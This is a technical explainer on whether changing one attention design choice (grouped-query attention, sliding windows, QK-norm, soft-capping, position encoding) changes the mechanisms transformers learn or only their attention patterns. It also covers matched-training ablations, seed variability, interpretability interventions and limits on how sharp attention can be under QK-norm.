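# Matched training runs that change one attention design choice: do the learned mechanisms change, or only the attention patterns?

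## How attention works, and which parts of it designers change

Attention moves information from one position in a text to another inside a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Good predictions depend on earlier material, such as a name or a number, which the attention layers retrieve.

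Since the first transformer in 2017, designers have changed attention in many small ways, mostly to save memory or keep training stable. Each change could alter the computation the model learns, only the point in training when that computation forms, or only the attention weights that researchers plot. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers use matched-training ablations, in which they train two or more models from scratch on the same data and with the same recipe, changing only one design feature.

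### What one head computes

A transformer holds a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand long) for each token. This vector is usually called the residual stream, because every layer adds its output to it without overwriting what is there. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the layer's output is the sum of its heads' separate outputs, so it makes sense to study one head at a time.

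Write $x_i$ for the stream at position $i$. The head multiplies it by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Queries and keys serve only for matching, while values carry content. The head scores the query at position $i$ against the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$; a mask removes later positions, since the model has to predict without seeing the future. The score is the attention logit, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key:

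$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A softmax turns the logits into positive weights that sum to one. The head averages the values with those weights, and a fourth matrix maps the average back to the width of the stream:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h_i = W_O r_i$$

This example uses invented numbers for the four tokens *Anna Kern met Anna*. Keys have four entries, so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$, and values have two to keep the example short. The query at the last token is (2, 0, 1, 0).

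| Token | Key | Dot product | Logit | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |
| Kern | (2, 1, 2, 0) | 6 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.76 | (0, 1) |
| met | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 | (1, 1) |
| Anna | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.10 | (1, 0) |

The weighted sum of the values is (0.24, 0.80). $W_O$ turns this sum into a vector the same size as the stream, which the layer adds to the stream at the second *Anna*. If this vector later raises the score of *Kern*, the model becomes more likely to write *Kern* next.

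The four weights are one row of the head's attention pattern. A common summary of a row is its attention entropy, $-\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$, which is low when the weight is concentrated on a few positions. Here it is 0.80, compared with 1.39 for four equal weights. Entropy depends heavily on the overall size of the logits. Doubling all four logits raises the weight on *Kern* from 0.76 to 0.96 without changing the ranking of the tokens.

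### Where a head reads, and what it copies

In these equations, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ appear only in the logits and determine where the head reads, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear only afterwards and determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK and OV circuits. To show the separation, they imagine running the model once to store every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns frozen. In a model built only from attention layers, the output of the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because the only nonlinearity is in computing the attention patterns.

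Heads in different layers can also combine, because a later head computes its queries, keys and values from a stream to which earlier heads have already added. The best-studied case is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe the circuit as two heads in different layers. The first copies into each token's stream some information about the token just before it, so that the stream at *Kern* records "comes after *Anna*". The second head builds its key at *Kern* from that record, and its query at the second *Anna* matches it. That would produce a row like the one in the table. (Designers can also build part of the first step in by hand, with "smeared" keys that blend each token's key with the previous one's.)

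Olsson and colleagues detect such heads by feeding a model a random token sequence twice in a row. A head counts if it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and its output raises the score of that same token. The sequence is random so that the model cannot have memorised it.

A retrieval head does a related job over longer distances, attending to a fact far back in the context and copying it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) links these heads to hallucination, which can rise sharply when they are pruned. An attention sink is a position rather than a head. It is usually the first token, and it receives a lot of attention whatever it contains. Each row of attention weights must sum to one, so a head still has to place its weight somewhere when no token is useful to it.

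### Why a pattern does not settle the mechanism

An attention pattern is the full table of weights $A$. A mechanism is the computation that produces a behaviour. Researchers trace it through heads and other components by intervening on them, for instance by zeroing one head's output and checking whether the prediction changes.

In the worked example, a head's attention pattern and its output can change independently. Both occurrences of *Anna* have the value (1, 0), so moving the 0.10 of attention weight from the first to the second would change the head's attention row but not its output. Changing $W_V$ instead would change the output and leave the row as it was.

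Real models behave this way too. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the early evidence. Jain and Wallace (2019) constructed attention weights very unlike the learned ones and got identical predictions. Serrano and Smith (2019) removed the tokens with the most attention, often to little effect, while removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused complete failure. Both studies used text classifiers much smaller than today's language models. More recently, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines three forms of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to side with its user. In all three, head 12 of layer 26 shifted its attention more than any other head but had no causal effect. Its attention shifted because of a state already in the residual stream.

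*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* trains transformers on artificial sequences for which the correct computation is known exactly, and finds that the task constrains only the heads' combined contribution. Two models could therefore carry out the same computation but divide it among their heads differently, which complicates comparisons between them.

### The parts designers change

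**Shared keys and values.** When a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens (the KV cache) and reloads them for every new token. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) identifies this loading as a severe bottleneck and proposes grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share one key head and one value head. In a 32-layer model with 32 heads per layer, 128 entries per head and two bytes per number, each token takes up 512 KiB of cache. Using 8 shared key-value heads per layer reduces this to 128 KiB, so the cache for a text of 65,536 tokens shrinks from 32 GiB to 8 GiB.

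When Ainslie and colleagues tested Google's T5 XXL model with eight groups, the time per sample fell from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds and the average task score barely changed, from 47.2 to 47.1. They converted a finished model and trained it a little further, rather than training a grouped model of that size from scratch, so their result is weak evidence about which heads would form if they shared keys and values from the start.

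In sliding-window attention (SWA), each token in a layer can attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. This saves computation, and it saves memory because the layer's cache stops growing once the window is full. Designers normally keep full attention in some layers. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) uses a 4,096-token window in three of every four layers and always gives the last layer full attention. At 65,536 tokens, its cache is about 30% of the size it would be with full attention in every layer.

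**Control of the logits.** If queries and keys grow during training, logits grow with them, rows collapse onto single positions and training can become unstable. QK-norm prevents this by rescaling queries and keys before the dot product:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{q}{\mathrm{RMS}(q)}\,\gamma^Q, \qquad \hat{k} = \frac{k}{\mathrm{RMS}(k)}\,\gamma^K$$

RMS is the root mean square of the entries, and the $\gamma$ are learned gains. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of QK-norm. Layerwise QK-norm computes one RMS over the queries of all heads in a layer, so one head's queries can still be larger than another's at a given token. Headwise QK-norm computes a separate RMS for each head, so only the learned gains, which are the same for every token, can set a head's scale.

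Soft-capping is an alternative that limits the size of the logits without changing the queries and keys. Google's *Gemma 2* (2024) replaces each logit $s$ with $c \tanh(s/c)$, where $c = 50$ in attention layers. A logit of 3 becomes 2.996, and a logit of 100 becomes 48.2.

**Position.** Apart from the mask, nothing in the attention equations depends on word order. Early GPT models added a learned vector for each absolute position to the token's embedding (its initial vector). Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because queries and keys both rotate, their dot product depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens. At position $t$, pair number $i$ turns by $t\,\theta^{-2i/r}$ radians, where $r$ is the number of rotated entries and $\theta$ is the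 chosen base. With the values in *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), $\theta = 500{,}000$ and $r = 128$, the fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, which lets it distinguish neighbouring tokens. The slowest completes a turn about every 2.6 million tokens, so position barely affects it.

ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts from each logit a penalty that grows with distance, at a fixed rate for each head, instead of using rotation. It was designed to let a model trained on short texts run on longer ones. NoPE uses no explicit position encoding. Sebastian Raschka (2025) explains in a survey of open model designs that token order still affects the model because the mask lets each token read only from itself and earlier tokens.

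**Gates and built-in sinks.** Some recent models multiply each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1 before $W_O$. This gate can shrink a head's output to almost nothing without changing its attention pattern. OpenAI's gpt-oss models give each head an extra learned logit that takes part in the softmax but belongs to no token, so it absorbs attention that would otherwise go to tokens.

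Most of these choices act on either where a head reads or what it writes, but not both. Windows, QK-norm, soft-capping, built-in sinks, RoPE and ALiBi affect where it reads, and the gate affects what it writes. GQA affects both because heads in a group share keys and values.

### Which models use which features

Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* tallies 138 open models as of early December 2026, and one model can count under several headings. Of these models, 96 use GQA or a close variant, 46 mix windowed or other local layers with global ones, and 36 use multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form. Only 4 keep separate keys and values for every head as their main mechanism.

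The models used most often in comparisons of attention are older and simpler than the newest releases. The details below come from Bertsch and colleagues, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Those for Meta's Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, and Olmo 3's layer count comes from *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026).

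| Model | Keys and values | Windowed layers | QK-norm | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 for 32 query heads | none | none | RoPE |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 for 32 query heads | none | headwise | RoPE |
| Olmo 3 7B | one per query head | 24 of 32 | layerwise | RoPE |
| Gemma 3 27B | shared | 5 of every 6 | headwise | RoPE |
| Trinity Large | shared | 3 of every 4 | yes | RoPE in windowed layers, NoPE in the rest |
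| Muse Spark Open | shared | 46 of 62 | yes, without learned gains | RoPE in windowed layers, NoPE in the rest |

Model families also change their attention design between versions. Gemma 3 replaced Gemma 2's soft-capping with QK-norm. Qwen has made a larger change. In the Qwen3.5 layout that *ArchSpace* (2026) describes, three of every four layers use Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent mechanism that keeps a running summary and has no ordinary attention pattern.

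### Why released models cannot settle the question

Suppose a researcher finds that attention sinks are weaker in Olmo 3 7B than in Llama 3 8B. The table lists three differences that could be the cause: separate keys and values, windows, and QK-norm. Olmo also normalises the output of each sub-layer, whereas Llama normalises the input. Differences in training data, tokenizer or optimiser settings might matter too. Raschka calls such comparisons "notoriously challenging" because datasets and training methods vary widely and developers often document them poorly.

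Llama and Qwen look like a more promising pair. *The novelty exposed* (2026), a study of 40 technical reports, compares the models' reference code and finds that QK-norm accounts for two added lines and two changed ones. The only other difference it lists is an optional sliding window that is off by default. But near-identical code doesn't mean the models were trained alike. Meta and Alibaba used different data and tokenizers, and Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, while Llama 3 8B has 32.

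Developers' own experiments don't always isolate the effect of a single design change. The OLMo 2 team moved the normalisation and added QK-norm, and showed that training became more stable. As Raschka notes, the published figure combines both changes, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Llama 3 adapts to long texts unusually easily, but outsiders could not tell whether its data or its architecture was responsible, because Meta never disclosed the pretraining data. To separate the two, Bertsch and colleagues trained OlmPool, a set of 26 models of roughly 7 billion parameters each, on identical data. They found evidence that the architecture was mainly responsible.

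## What a matched run must hold fixed, and how to tell a changed mechanism from a changed pattern

Bertsch and colleagues matched all 26 models in OlmPool by training them with the same tokenizer, the same texts in the same order and the same schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. This removes most of the differences that spoil a comparison of Llama with Olmo. Some remain because a change to attention usually changes which parameters the model has.

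### What researchers can and cannot hold fixed

A random number generator produces a training run's starting weights from a value called the seed. Two models with identical lists of parameters can start from identical weights. But QK-norm adds learned gains that have no counterpart in a model without it, and sharing keys changes the shape of $W_K$. Bertsch and colleagues reused the same starting weights wherever they fitted and drew new values for the rest. Even then, the models compute different logits from the first step, because QK-norm normalises the queries and keys.

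Sharing keys and values across heads also removes parameters. Take a 32-layer model with 32 heads of 128 entries each and a residual stream of 4,096 entries. If every head has its own keys and values, $W_K$ and $W_V$ together hold 33.6 million parameters per layer. With 8 shared key-value heads, they hold 8.4 million. Across all 32 layers, the model loses about 0.8 billion parameters, roughly a tenth of its size.

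The usual way to replace the lost parameters is to widen the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention layers and process each token separately. If a feed-forward layer has three weight matrices, as in Llama, it has to become 2,048 units wider. The two models then differ in their feed-forward layers too. Bertsch and colleagues made this kind of adjustment and noted that it should favour the models with shared keys, which makes it a cautious choice for testing whether shared keys do harm. But it makes it harder to tell which parts of the model took over a head's function, since the wider feed-forward layers might perform some of it.

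Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, replaced QK-norm with a method that adds a weight matrix, so they narrowed the feed-forward layers slightly to compensate. Within each model size, from 190 million to 7 billion parameters, they used the same seeds for starting weights and data.

Some comparisons are impossible because one of the two models fails to train. In OlmPool, every model that normalised the output of its sub-layers and lacked QK-norm diverged (its loss rose uncontrollably) before 140 billion tokens. So at these settings, removing QK-norm from the Olmo 3 design also requires moving the normalisation away from the sub-layer outputs.

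### Equal parameters, equal compute or equal loss

The choice of what to match can change a study's result. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) show this in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, where they removed all the feed-forward layers. Their attention-only model has 20 layers and 24.13 million parameters, and uses about 0.40 billion operations per training token. They compared it with three ordinary transformers, each matched to it in one respect. The last column shows how much lower each transformer's loss was than the attention-only model's after 105 billion tokens, in nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural).

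| What the ordinary model matches | Layers | Parameters | Operations per token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 4 | 24.12 million | 0.20 billion | 0.0055 |
| Compute | 9 | 43 million | 0.39 billion | 0.263 |
| Depth | 20 | 87 million | 0.72 billion | 0.470 |

Feed-forward layers are nearly dispensable or very valuable, depending on the row. Ndubuaku and colleagues sensibly report all three rows without calling any of them the fair one. The parameter-matched row is flawed for a study of mechanisms because a four-layer model cannot contain a circuit that needs five heads in sequence, so the two models could hardly both learn such a circuit.

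Most attention designs change these quantities much less, and a study can keep depth fixed while matching parameter counts closely. Windowed attention doesn't change the parameter count, but it reduces computation. If a researcher uses the saved computation for extra training, the two models will no longer have seen the same data.

If a design slows learning, its model will be less far along after the same number of tokens, and its attention patterns may look different for that reason alone. Researchers can control for this by comparing checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) at which both models have the same loss. If the difference disappears, it came from the speed of learning. However, the two checkpoints then come from different points in the learning-rate schedule, and models with equal loss can still have different abilities. Bertsch and colleagues' models, for example, scored almost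 the same on short texts but very differently on long ones.

### Optimisation as a hidden second variable

A learning rate that suits one design may not suit another, so Ndubuaku and colleagues tuned it separately for each model, using 17 training runs of 5 billion tokens. With AdamW, the standard optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates), the attention-only model did best at a rate of 0.0006 and the parameter-matched transformer at 0.0024. The transformer's advantage was 0.068 nats with each model at its own best rate but 0.037 nats with both at 0.0006, so using that shared rate would have hidden almost half of the difference.

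The choice of optimiser also mattered, but only early in training. At 5 billion tokens, the attention-only model did better with Muon, a newer optimiser, than with AdamW by 0.022 nats, while the ordinary transformer did better with AdamW by 0.017 nats. At 30 billion tokens, neither difference exceeded about 0.002 nats. A study that stopped at 5 billion tokens would have reported an interaction between architecture and optimiser that disappears with further training.

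Ndubuaku and colleagues also removed QK-norm from the attention-only model. At the tuned learning rate, the run diverged and ended with a loss of 8.28, compared with 2.13 for the intact model. They are right to restrict the claim to that learning rate, because Tao and colleagues trained models without QK-norm at five sizes up to 7 billion parameters, and each finished with a loss within 0.1 nats of the matching model with QK-norm. A lower rate might have kept the attention-only run from diverging, but then the two models would have differed in learning rate as well as in QK-norm.

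All this would be a minor nuisance if the learning rate affected only how good a model gets. It also affects what attention looks like. Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, worked out why for a one-layer model. Each of its artificial sequences contains $m$ positions with tokens that identify the right answer and $n$ positions with filler. Training reduces to the growth of two numbers, $\mu_{QK}$ for the strength of the matching and $\mu_{OV}$ for the strength of the output. The share of attention on informative tokens is

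$$\alpha = \frac{m\,e^{\mu_{QK}}}{m\,e^{\mu_{QK}} + n}$$

and, with $M$ possible answers, the probability of the right one is

$$p = \frac{e^{\alpha\mu_{OV}}}{e^{\alpha\mu_{OV}} + M - 1}$$

The prediction depends only on the product $\alpha\mu_{OV}$. With five possible answers, a model with $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\mu_{OV} = 20$ gives the right one a probability of 0.99, and so does a model with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\mu_{OV} = 6.67$. Their predictions are the same even though the first model has diffuse attention and the second has sharp attention.

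Learning speed determines which of these equivalent solutions training reaches. Until attention saturates, $\mu_{OV}$ grows in proportion to $\ln(1+t)$, where $t$ is training time, and $\mu_{QK}$ grows in proportion to $(\ln(1+t))^2$ times the ratio of the query-key learning rate to the output-value learning rate. In simulations, a ratio of 100 put almost all attention on the informative tokens and a ratio of 0.01 left it almost uniform, but the loss went to zero in both cases. Multiplying $W_O$ and $W_V$ into a single matrix before training also sharpened attention, even though this doesn't change what the model can compute here.

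The effect also appears in real text. Vashisht and Ramaswamy raised only the query-key learning rate, by a factor of 20 for a six-layer model that answers questions about a passage and by a factor of 100 for a one-layer model of subject-verb agreement. The models then put a large fraction of their attention on tokens that annotators had marked as relevant in 43% of question-answering examples, up from 13%, and in 77% of agreement examples, up from 42%. Task scores rose by about one point or less. Vashisht and Ramaswamy warn that sharper attention doesn't by itself give a trustworthy explanation of the model's reasoning.

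QK-norm normalises queries and keys, which changes how far a given weight update moves the logits. In any comparison involving QK-norm, two models with the same nominal learning rate may therefore still learn their queries and keys at different speeds.

Components outside attention can have similar effects. In *Learning Less Is More*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-style model with 270 million parameters and cut the query-key learning rate in the upper half of the model to a quarter of its usual value, but only for roughly the first 4% of training. 3% of the way through training, mean attention entropy in the upper layers was 0.97, against 0.62 in the unmodified run. The final model was slightly better, with a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 26.3 against 26.8. Halving the learning rate for all parameters throughout training raised perplexity to 31.4, so the benefit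 didn't come from slower learning in general.

They then kept attention fixed and replaced the feed-forward layers with SwiGLU, a gated type that multiplies two projections of its input together. Entropy at the 3% mark rose from 0.62 to 0.71. Replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm left entropy at 0.62. Zhu and colleagues propose that ungated feed-forward layers write larger, still unstable signals into the residual stream early on, and that upper heads lock onto them. Whether or not this explanation is complete, a difference in attention entropy between two released models may have nothing to do with how their attention works.

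### How much two seeds differ

Chance alone can produce different circuits. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, trained three transformers of identical design, with 12 layers and one head per layer, on a lookup task. Each input contains pairs such as *a b*, *b c* and *c d*, mixed with pairs from other chains, and the model has to follow the chain from *a* to *d*. All three models learned the task, and each used only four of its 12 heads, although three are enough. In every model the first useful head linked the two members of a pair, much as an induction circuit begins, but the rest of the circuit differed greatly between models.

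If Muşat had given each of the three runs a different attention design, the result would have looked like strong evidence that design shapes mechanism. The set-up leaves unusual freedom, with eight layers of heads to spare. Even so, any such claim requires, at a minimum, a larger difference between designs than between seeds.

The results for language models are more reassuring, at least for behaviour and timing. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Overall accuracy varied little between runs of the same size, but individual answers varied more. Agreement between runs, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), settled at about 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, that corresponds to the same choice about 62% of the time. Two of the 410-million-parameter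 runs were outliers whose loss spiked during training, and a researcher whose only run of a design was one of these would probably have blamed the design. The seeds changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches, so these runs can't show which matters more.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, searched nine seeds at each of four of these sizes for heads that attend to the previous token. Such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in nearly every case. Their growth curves correlated at 0.99 on average between seeds of the same size. The layer where they appeared was less consistent, and in the smallest model it was layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

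Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured stability for heads of every kind across 26 small model designs, with 50 or 5 runs each. They compared a head's attention patterns on a fixed set of prompts with those of every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the best match. Averaging these matches over runs gives a score of at most 1. In an eight-layer model, the first layer scored 1.0 and the fifth about 0.70. Middle layers were generally the least stable. Stability also fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, which matters for studies that compare patterns over thousands of tokens.

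Replacing the Adam optimiser with AdamW, which shrinks weights steadily in a separate step, made heads in the deeper models clearly more alike across seeds and left perplexity almost unchanged. Bali and colleagues also found the residual stream more stable than the heads, but they measured its similarity differently, with a measure that ignores rotations, so the size of that gap is hard to interpret. The head score compares attention patterns, so the chance variation in circuits could be larger or smaller than the variation it measures.

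Some of the apparent variation may come from how researchers compare models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) presents evidence that two seeds learn the same features along different directions in the residual stream, in models ranging from a two-layer transformer to a Pythia model with 70 million parameters. A rotation lines these directions up, while comparing the weights directly makes the two models look unrelated. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports the compatible finding that four seeds of a small model had the same large-scale organisation across all heads but differed in the details.

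Training both designs with the same seeds and comparing them pair by pair removes some of the noise. To estimate how much remains, Ndubuaku and colleagues trained two versions of a model whose normalisation was mathematically equivalent but written differently, and the losses differed by 0.0015 nats. The parameter-matched transformer's loss was lower than the attention-only model's by 0.0055 nats in one seed pair and 0.0054 in another, a small but credible advantage compared with that noise. In a third pair, the attention-only model's loss was lower by 0.049 because the transformer became unstable near the end of training.

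Pairing runs doesn't always make a small effect clear. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that, across three seeds, 3-billion-parameter models trained first on artificial bracket sequences gained an average of 1.7 to 1.9 points on downstream tasks. On a grammar benchmark, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a study with one seed could have reported either a loss or a gain. Repeated runs take a lot of compute at larger sizes, though Bertsch and colleagues checked the effect of new starting weights at 7 billion parameters.

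### From pattern statistics to interventions

Suppose two matched models differ by more than their seeds do. What the difference means depends on how the researcher measured it.

Pattern statistics, such as the entropy of a head's attention rows and its weight on the first or previous token, take the least compute to measure. They can show that the patterns changed, but not whether the mechanism did. Trott, whose study relies on such a statistic, points out that a previous-token head must attend to the previous token, but that attending to it doesn't prove a head functions as one.

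Head scores, such as the repeated-sequence test for induction heads, can measure what a head copies as well as where it attends. A researcher can use them to tell whether a kind of head exists and when it forms, but not whether the model relies on it.

To test whether a model relies on a head, researchers disable it by zeroing its output or making its attention pattern uniform. Muşat also tested whole circuits. He replaced each useful head's pattern with an artificial one that put all its weight on the position his hypothesis predicted, and he blanked the patterns of the other heads. With every head replaced at once, the error stayed below 0.05, so the proposed circuit was enough to do the task. Removing the first head then raised the error only to between 0.05 and 0.1, but removing any other single link raised it to between 0.17 and 0.89.

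Knockouts need controls, because removing any set of heads may do some damage. The usual control removes the same number of heads, chosen at random from the same layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) shows that a single random draw can be misleading. In OLMo 1B, the results of eight further draws were within about one percentage point of each other, but in Pythia 1B the result depended mostly on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws whenever a control has a large or unexpected effect. A weak knockout effect is also ambiguous, since transformers can contain backup heads that take over only when the main ones fail.

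Path patching tests the connection between two components, whereas knocking out both would show only that each matters. In the induction circuit for *Anna Kern met Anna*, an early head marks *Kern* as following *Anna*. A researcher runs the model on a second text, *Lena Kern met Anna*, and saves the early head's output at *Kern*. She then reruns the first text and feeds the saved output into the induction head's key at *Kern*, leaving every other route unchanged. If attention to *Kern* drops sharply and the model stops predicting *Kern*, the early head acts through that key.

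A researcher can also alter one quantity and leave the rest unchanged. Zhu and colleagues set the upper layers' queries and keys to zero, which makes all logits equal, so heads still attend to earlier tokens but weight them equally. Tao and colleagues shuffled the lengths of key vectors between texts without changing their directions, which raised the loss in models without QK-norm but barely affected it in models with QK-norm. Such tests suit attention designs because a design such as QK-norm acts on one of these quantities.

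### Four possible outcomes

For a given behaviour, the tests can lead to four conclusions.

| | Same mechanism | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| **Same pattern** | The design choice doesn't matter for this behaviour | Heads read from the same places but copy something else, or later layers use it differently |
| **Different pattern** | Different attention weights carry out the same computation | Where heads read and what the model computes have both changed |

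Vashisht and Ramaswamy's one-layer model is a case where the attention pattern changes but the mechanism stays the same. Whatever the learning rates, the model finds the informative tokens and maps them to an answer, and only the balance between attention and output strength shifts. A changed mechanism with an unchanged pattern is the easiest case to miss, because plots of attention look normal. This would happen if a gate shrank a head's output to zero without changing where the head attends.

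Zhu and colleagues' two runs belong in the lower right if reliance on selective reading counts as part of the mechanism. At 3% of training, zeroing the upper queries and keys raised perplexity by 82 in the unmodified model and by 0.35 in the model with slowed learning. At the end of training, the increases were 146 and 17, whereas the slowed model would have caught up if it had only been late.

Even here, the pattern may not have caused the improvement. In another run, Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for low entropy, which directly raised upper-layer entropy from 0.62 to 0.80. Perplexity improved by 0.06, compared with 0.59 from slowing the queries and keys. The comparison isn't perfect, because slowing raised entropy further, to 0.97. But it suggests that most of the benefit of slowing came from something other than spread-out attention.

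The number of results in the right-hand column also depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Trott lists five ways in which two circuits can correspond: they perform the same function, sit in similar layers, form at similar times, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Muşat's three models correspond in function but in few of the other ways. Function and connections are the useful criteria for comparing designs. Layer position varies too much between seeds for a difference in it to count as a change of mechanism, and a difference in when a circuit forms is evidence about timing rather than mechanism.

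## What theory says each design choice permits or rules out

If one of two matched models lacks a mechanism, its design may be unable to carry out the computation with any weights, or training may not have produced weights that can. A proof can show that no weights would work, but only training runs can show what a capable design learns.

### How large a lead sharp attention needs

A head that retrieves one fact from a long text has to put most of its weight on a single key. Suppose a row has $n$ keys, the right one has logit $s$ and all the others have logit zero. The right key then gets the weight

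$$w = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + n - 1}, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad s = \ln\frac{w\,(n-1)}{1-w}$$

For a head to put 90% of its weight on one key against 32,767 others, that key's score must exceed theirs by ln(9 × 32,767), or about 12.6. Doubling the length of the text adds about 0.7 to the required gap.

Without QK-norm, a head can reach any lead if training makes its queries and keys long enough. Headwise QK-norm fixes their lengths. With learned gains of one, every query and key has a root mean square of 1, and therefore a length of $\sqrt{d_k}$. If $\theta$ is the angle between them, the logit is

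$$s = \frac{q \cdot k}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \sqrt{d_k}\,\cos\theta \le \sqrt{d_k}$$

For a head of width 128, the ceiling is about 11.3. RoPE doesn't change it, because rotating a vector preserves its length. The table gives the largest weight one key can get when its logit is at this ceiling and the other logits are zero. The last column gives the gain needed to bring that weight to 90%, assuming every entry of the queries and keys has the same gain.

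| Keys in the row | Lead needed for 90% | Largest weight with gains of one | Gain needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 9.1 | 99% | 0.90 |
| 8,192 | 11.2 | 91% | 1.00 |
| 32,768 | 12.6 | 71% | 1.06 |
| 65,536 | 13.3 | 56% | 1.08 |
| 1,048,576 | 16.1 | 7% | 1.19 |

Reducing the head width to 64 lowers the ceiling to 8 and cuts the largest attention weight among 32,768 keys from 71% to 8%.

Setting all the other logits to zero is a simplification. Liao and Liang (2026) use the same formula for a small model in *Shortcut Before Circuit* and point out that it best describes a head that has not yet learned which positions to suppress. Suppression helps a head that always reads the same key, such as an attention sink. If the query has a cosine of −0.12 with every other key, the weight on the sink rises from 71% to just over 90%.

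It doesn't help a head that must be able to find any key. Give each key $k_j$ its own query $q_j$, scale them all to length one, and write $\bar{k}$ for the average key. Averaged over all the keys, the right key's lead in cosine is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j q_j \cdot (k_j - \bar{k}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{1 - \lVert \bar{k} \rVert^2} \;\le\; 1$$

That is an average lead of at most about 11.3 in logits. For one of 32,768 keys to get 90% of the weight, its logit must exceed the average of the others by at least 12.6, because for a given average, uneven logits among the other keys only increase their combined weight. So with gains of one, no head of width 128 can give 90% of its weight to each of 32,768 keys in turn.

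### How gains, layerwise norms and soft-caps move the ceiling

The gains are learned, however, and small increases are enough. If every gain is $\gamma$, the ceiling rises by a factor of $\gamma^2$. *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers* (Henry, Dachapally and colleagues, 2020), which introduced QK-norm, had already noted that cosines lie too close together for a softmax to give irrelevant words almost no weight. It multiplies the cosines by a learned number that starts at $\log_2(L^2 - L)$, where $L$ is close to the longest sequence length in the training data. For sequences of 75 tokens, this number starts at 12.4, although a lead of 6.5 would be enough to give one token 90% of the attention. For 32,768 tokens, it would start at 30.

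Gains do grow in practice. In *QK-Normed MLA*, a 2026 paper on combining QK-norm with compressed keys and values, the largest logit rises slowly during training and then levels off, which is consistent with the gains growing slowly.

A head is unlikely to reach a cosine of 1, because its queries and keys have to serve many different tokens. With a cosine of 0.5 for the right key and gains of one, the largest weight among 32,768 keys is under 1%, and raising it to 90% takes gains of about 1.5. Gains of that size are still attainable, so the ceiling alone doesn't rule out sharp attention in a trained model with QK-norm. But the gains are the same for every token, so they cannot restore the token-specific magnitude that Tao and colleagues show QK-norm removes.

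Layerwise QK-norm leaves more room, because it fixes only the total squared length of a token's queries across all the heads, and does the same for its keys. If a layer has $H$ heads and one of them has a share $f$ of both totals, its ceiling is

$$s \le H f \sqrt{d_k}$$

With 32 heads and equal shares, the ceiling is again 11.3. A head with twice its equal share has a ceiling of 22.6, and a ceiling of 12.6 takes a share of only 3.5%, compared with an equal share of 3.1%. Raising one head's ceiling leaves less room for the others, because the ceilings still average at most 11.3 for any pair of tokens. But the shares can change from token to token, so a head can be sharp where needed and leave room for others elsewhere. This dependence between heads also means that layerwise QK-norm requires extra communication when several chips divide a layer's queries and keys among them, a problem that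 *SwiftQK* (2026) addresses.

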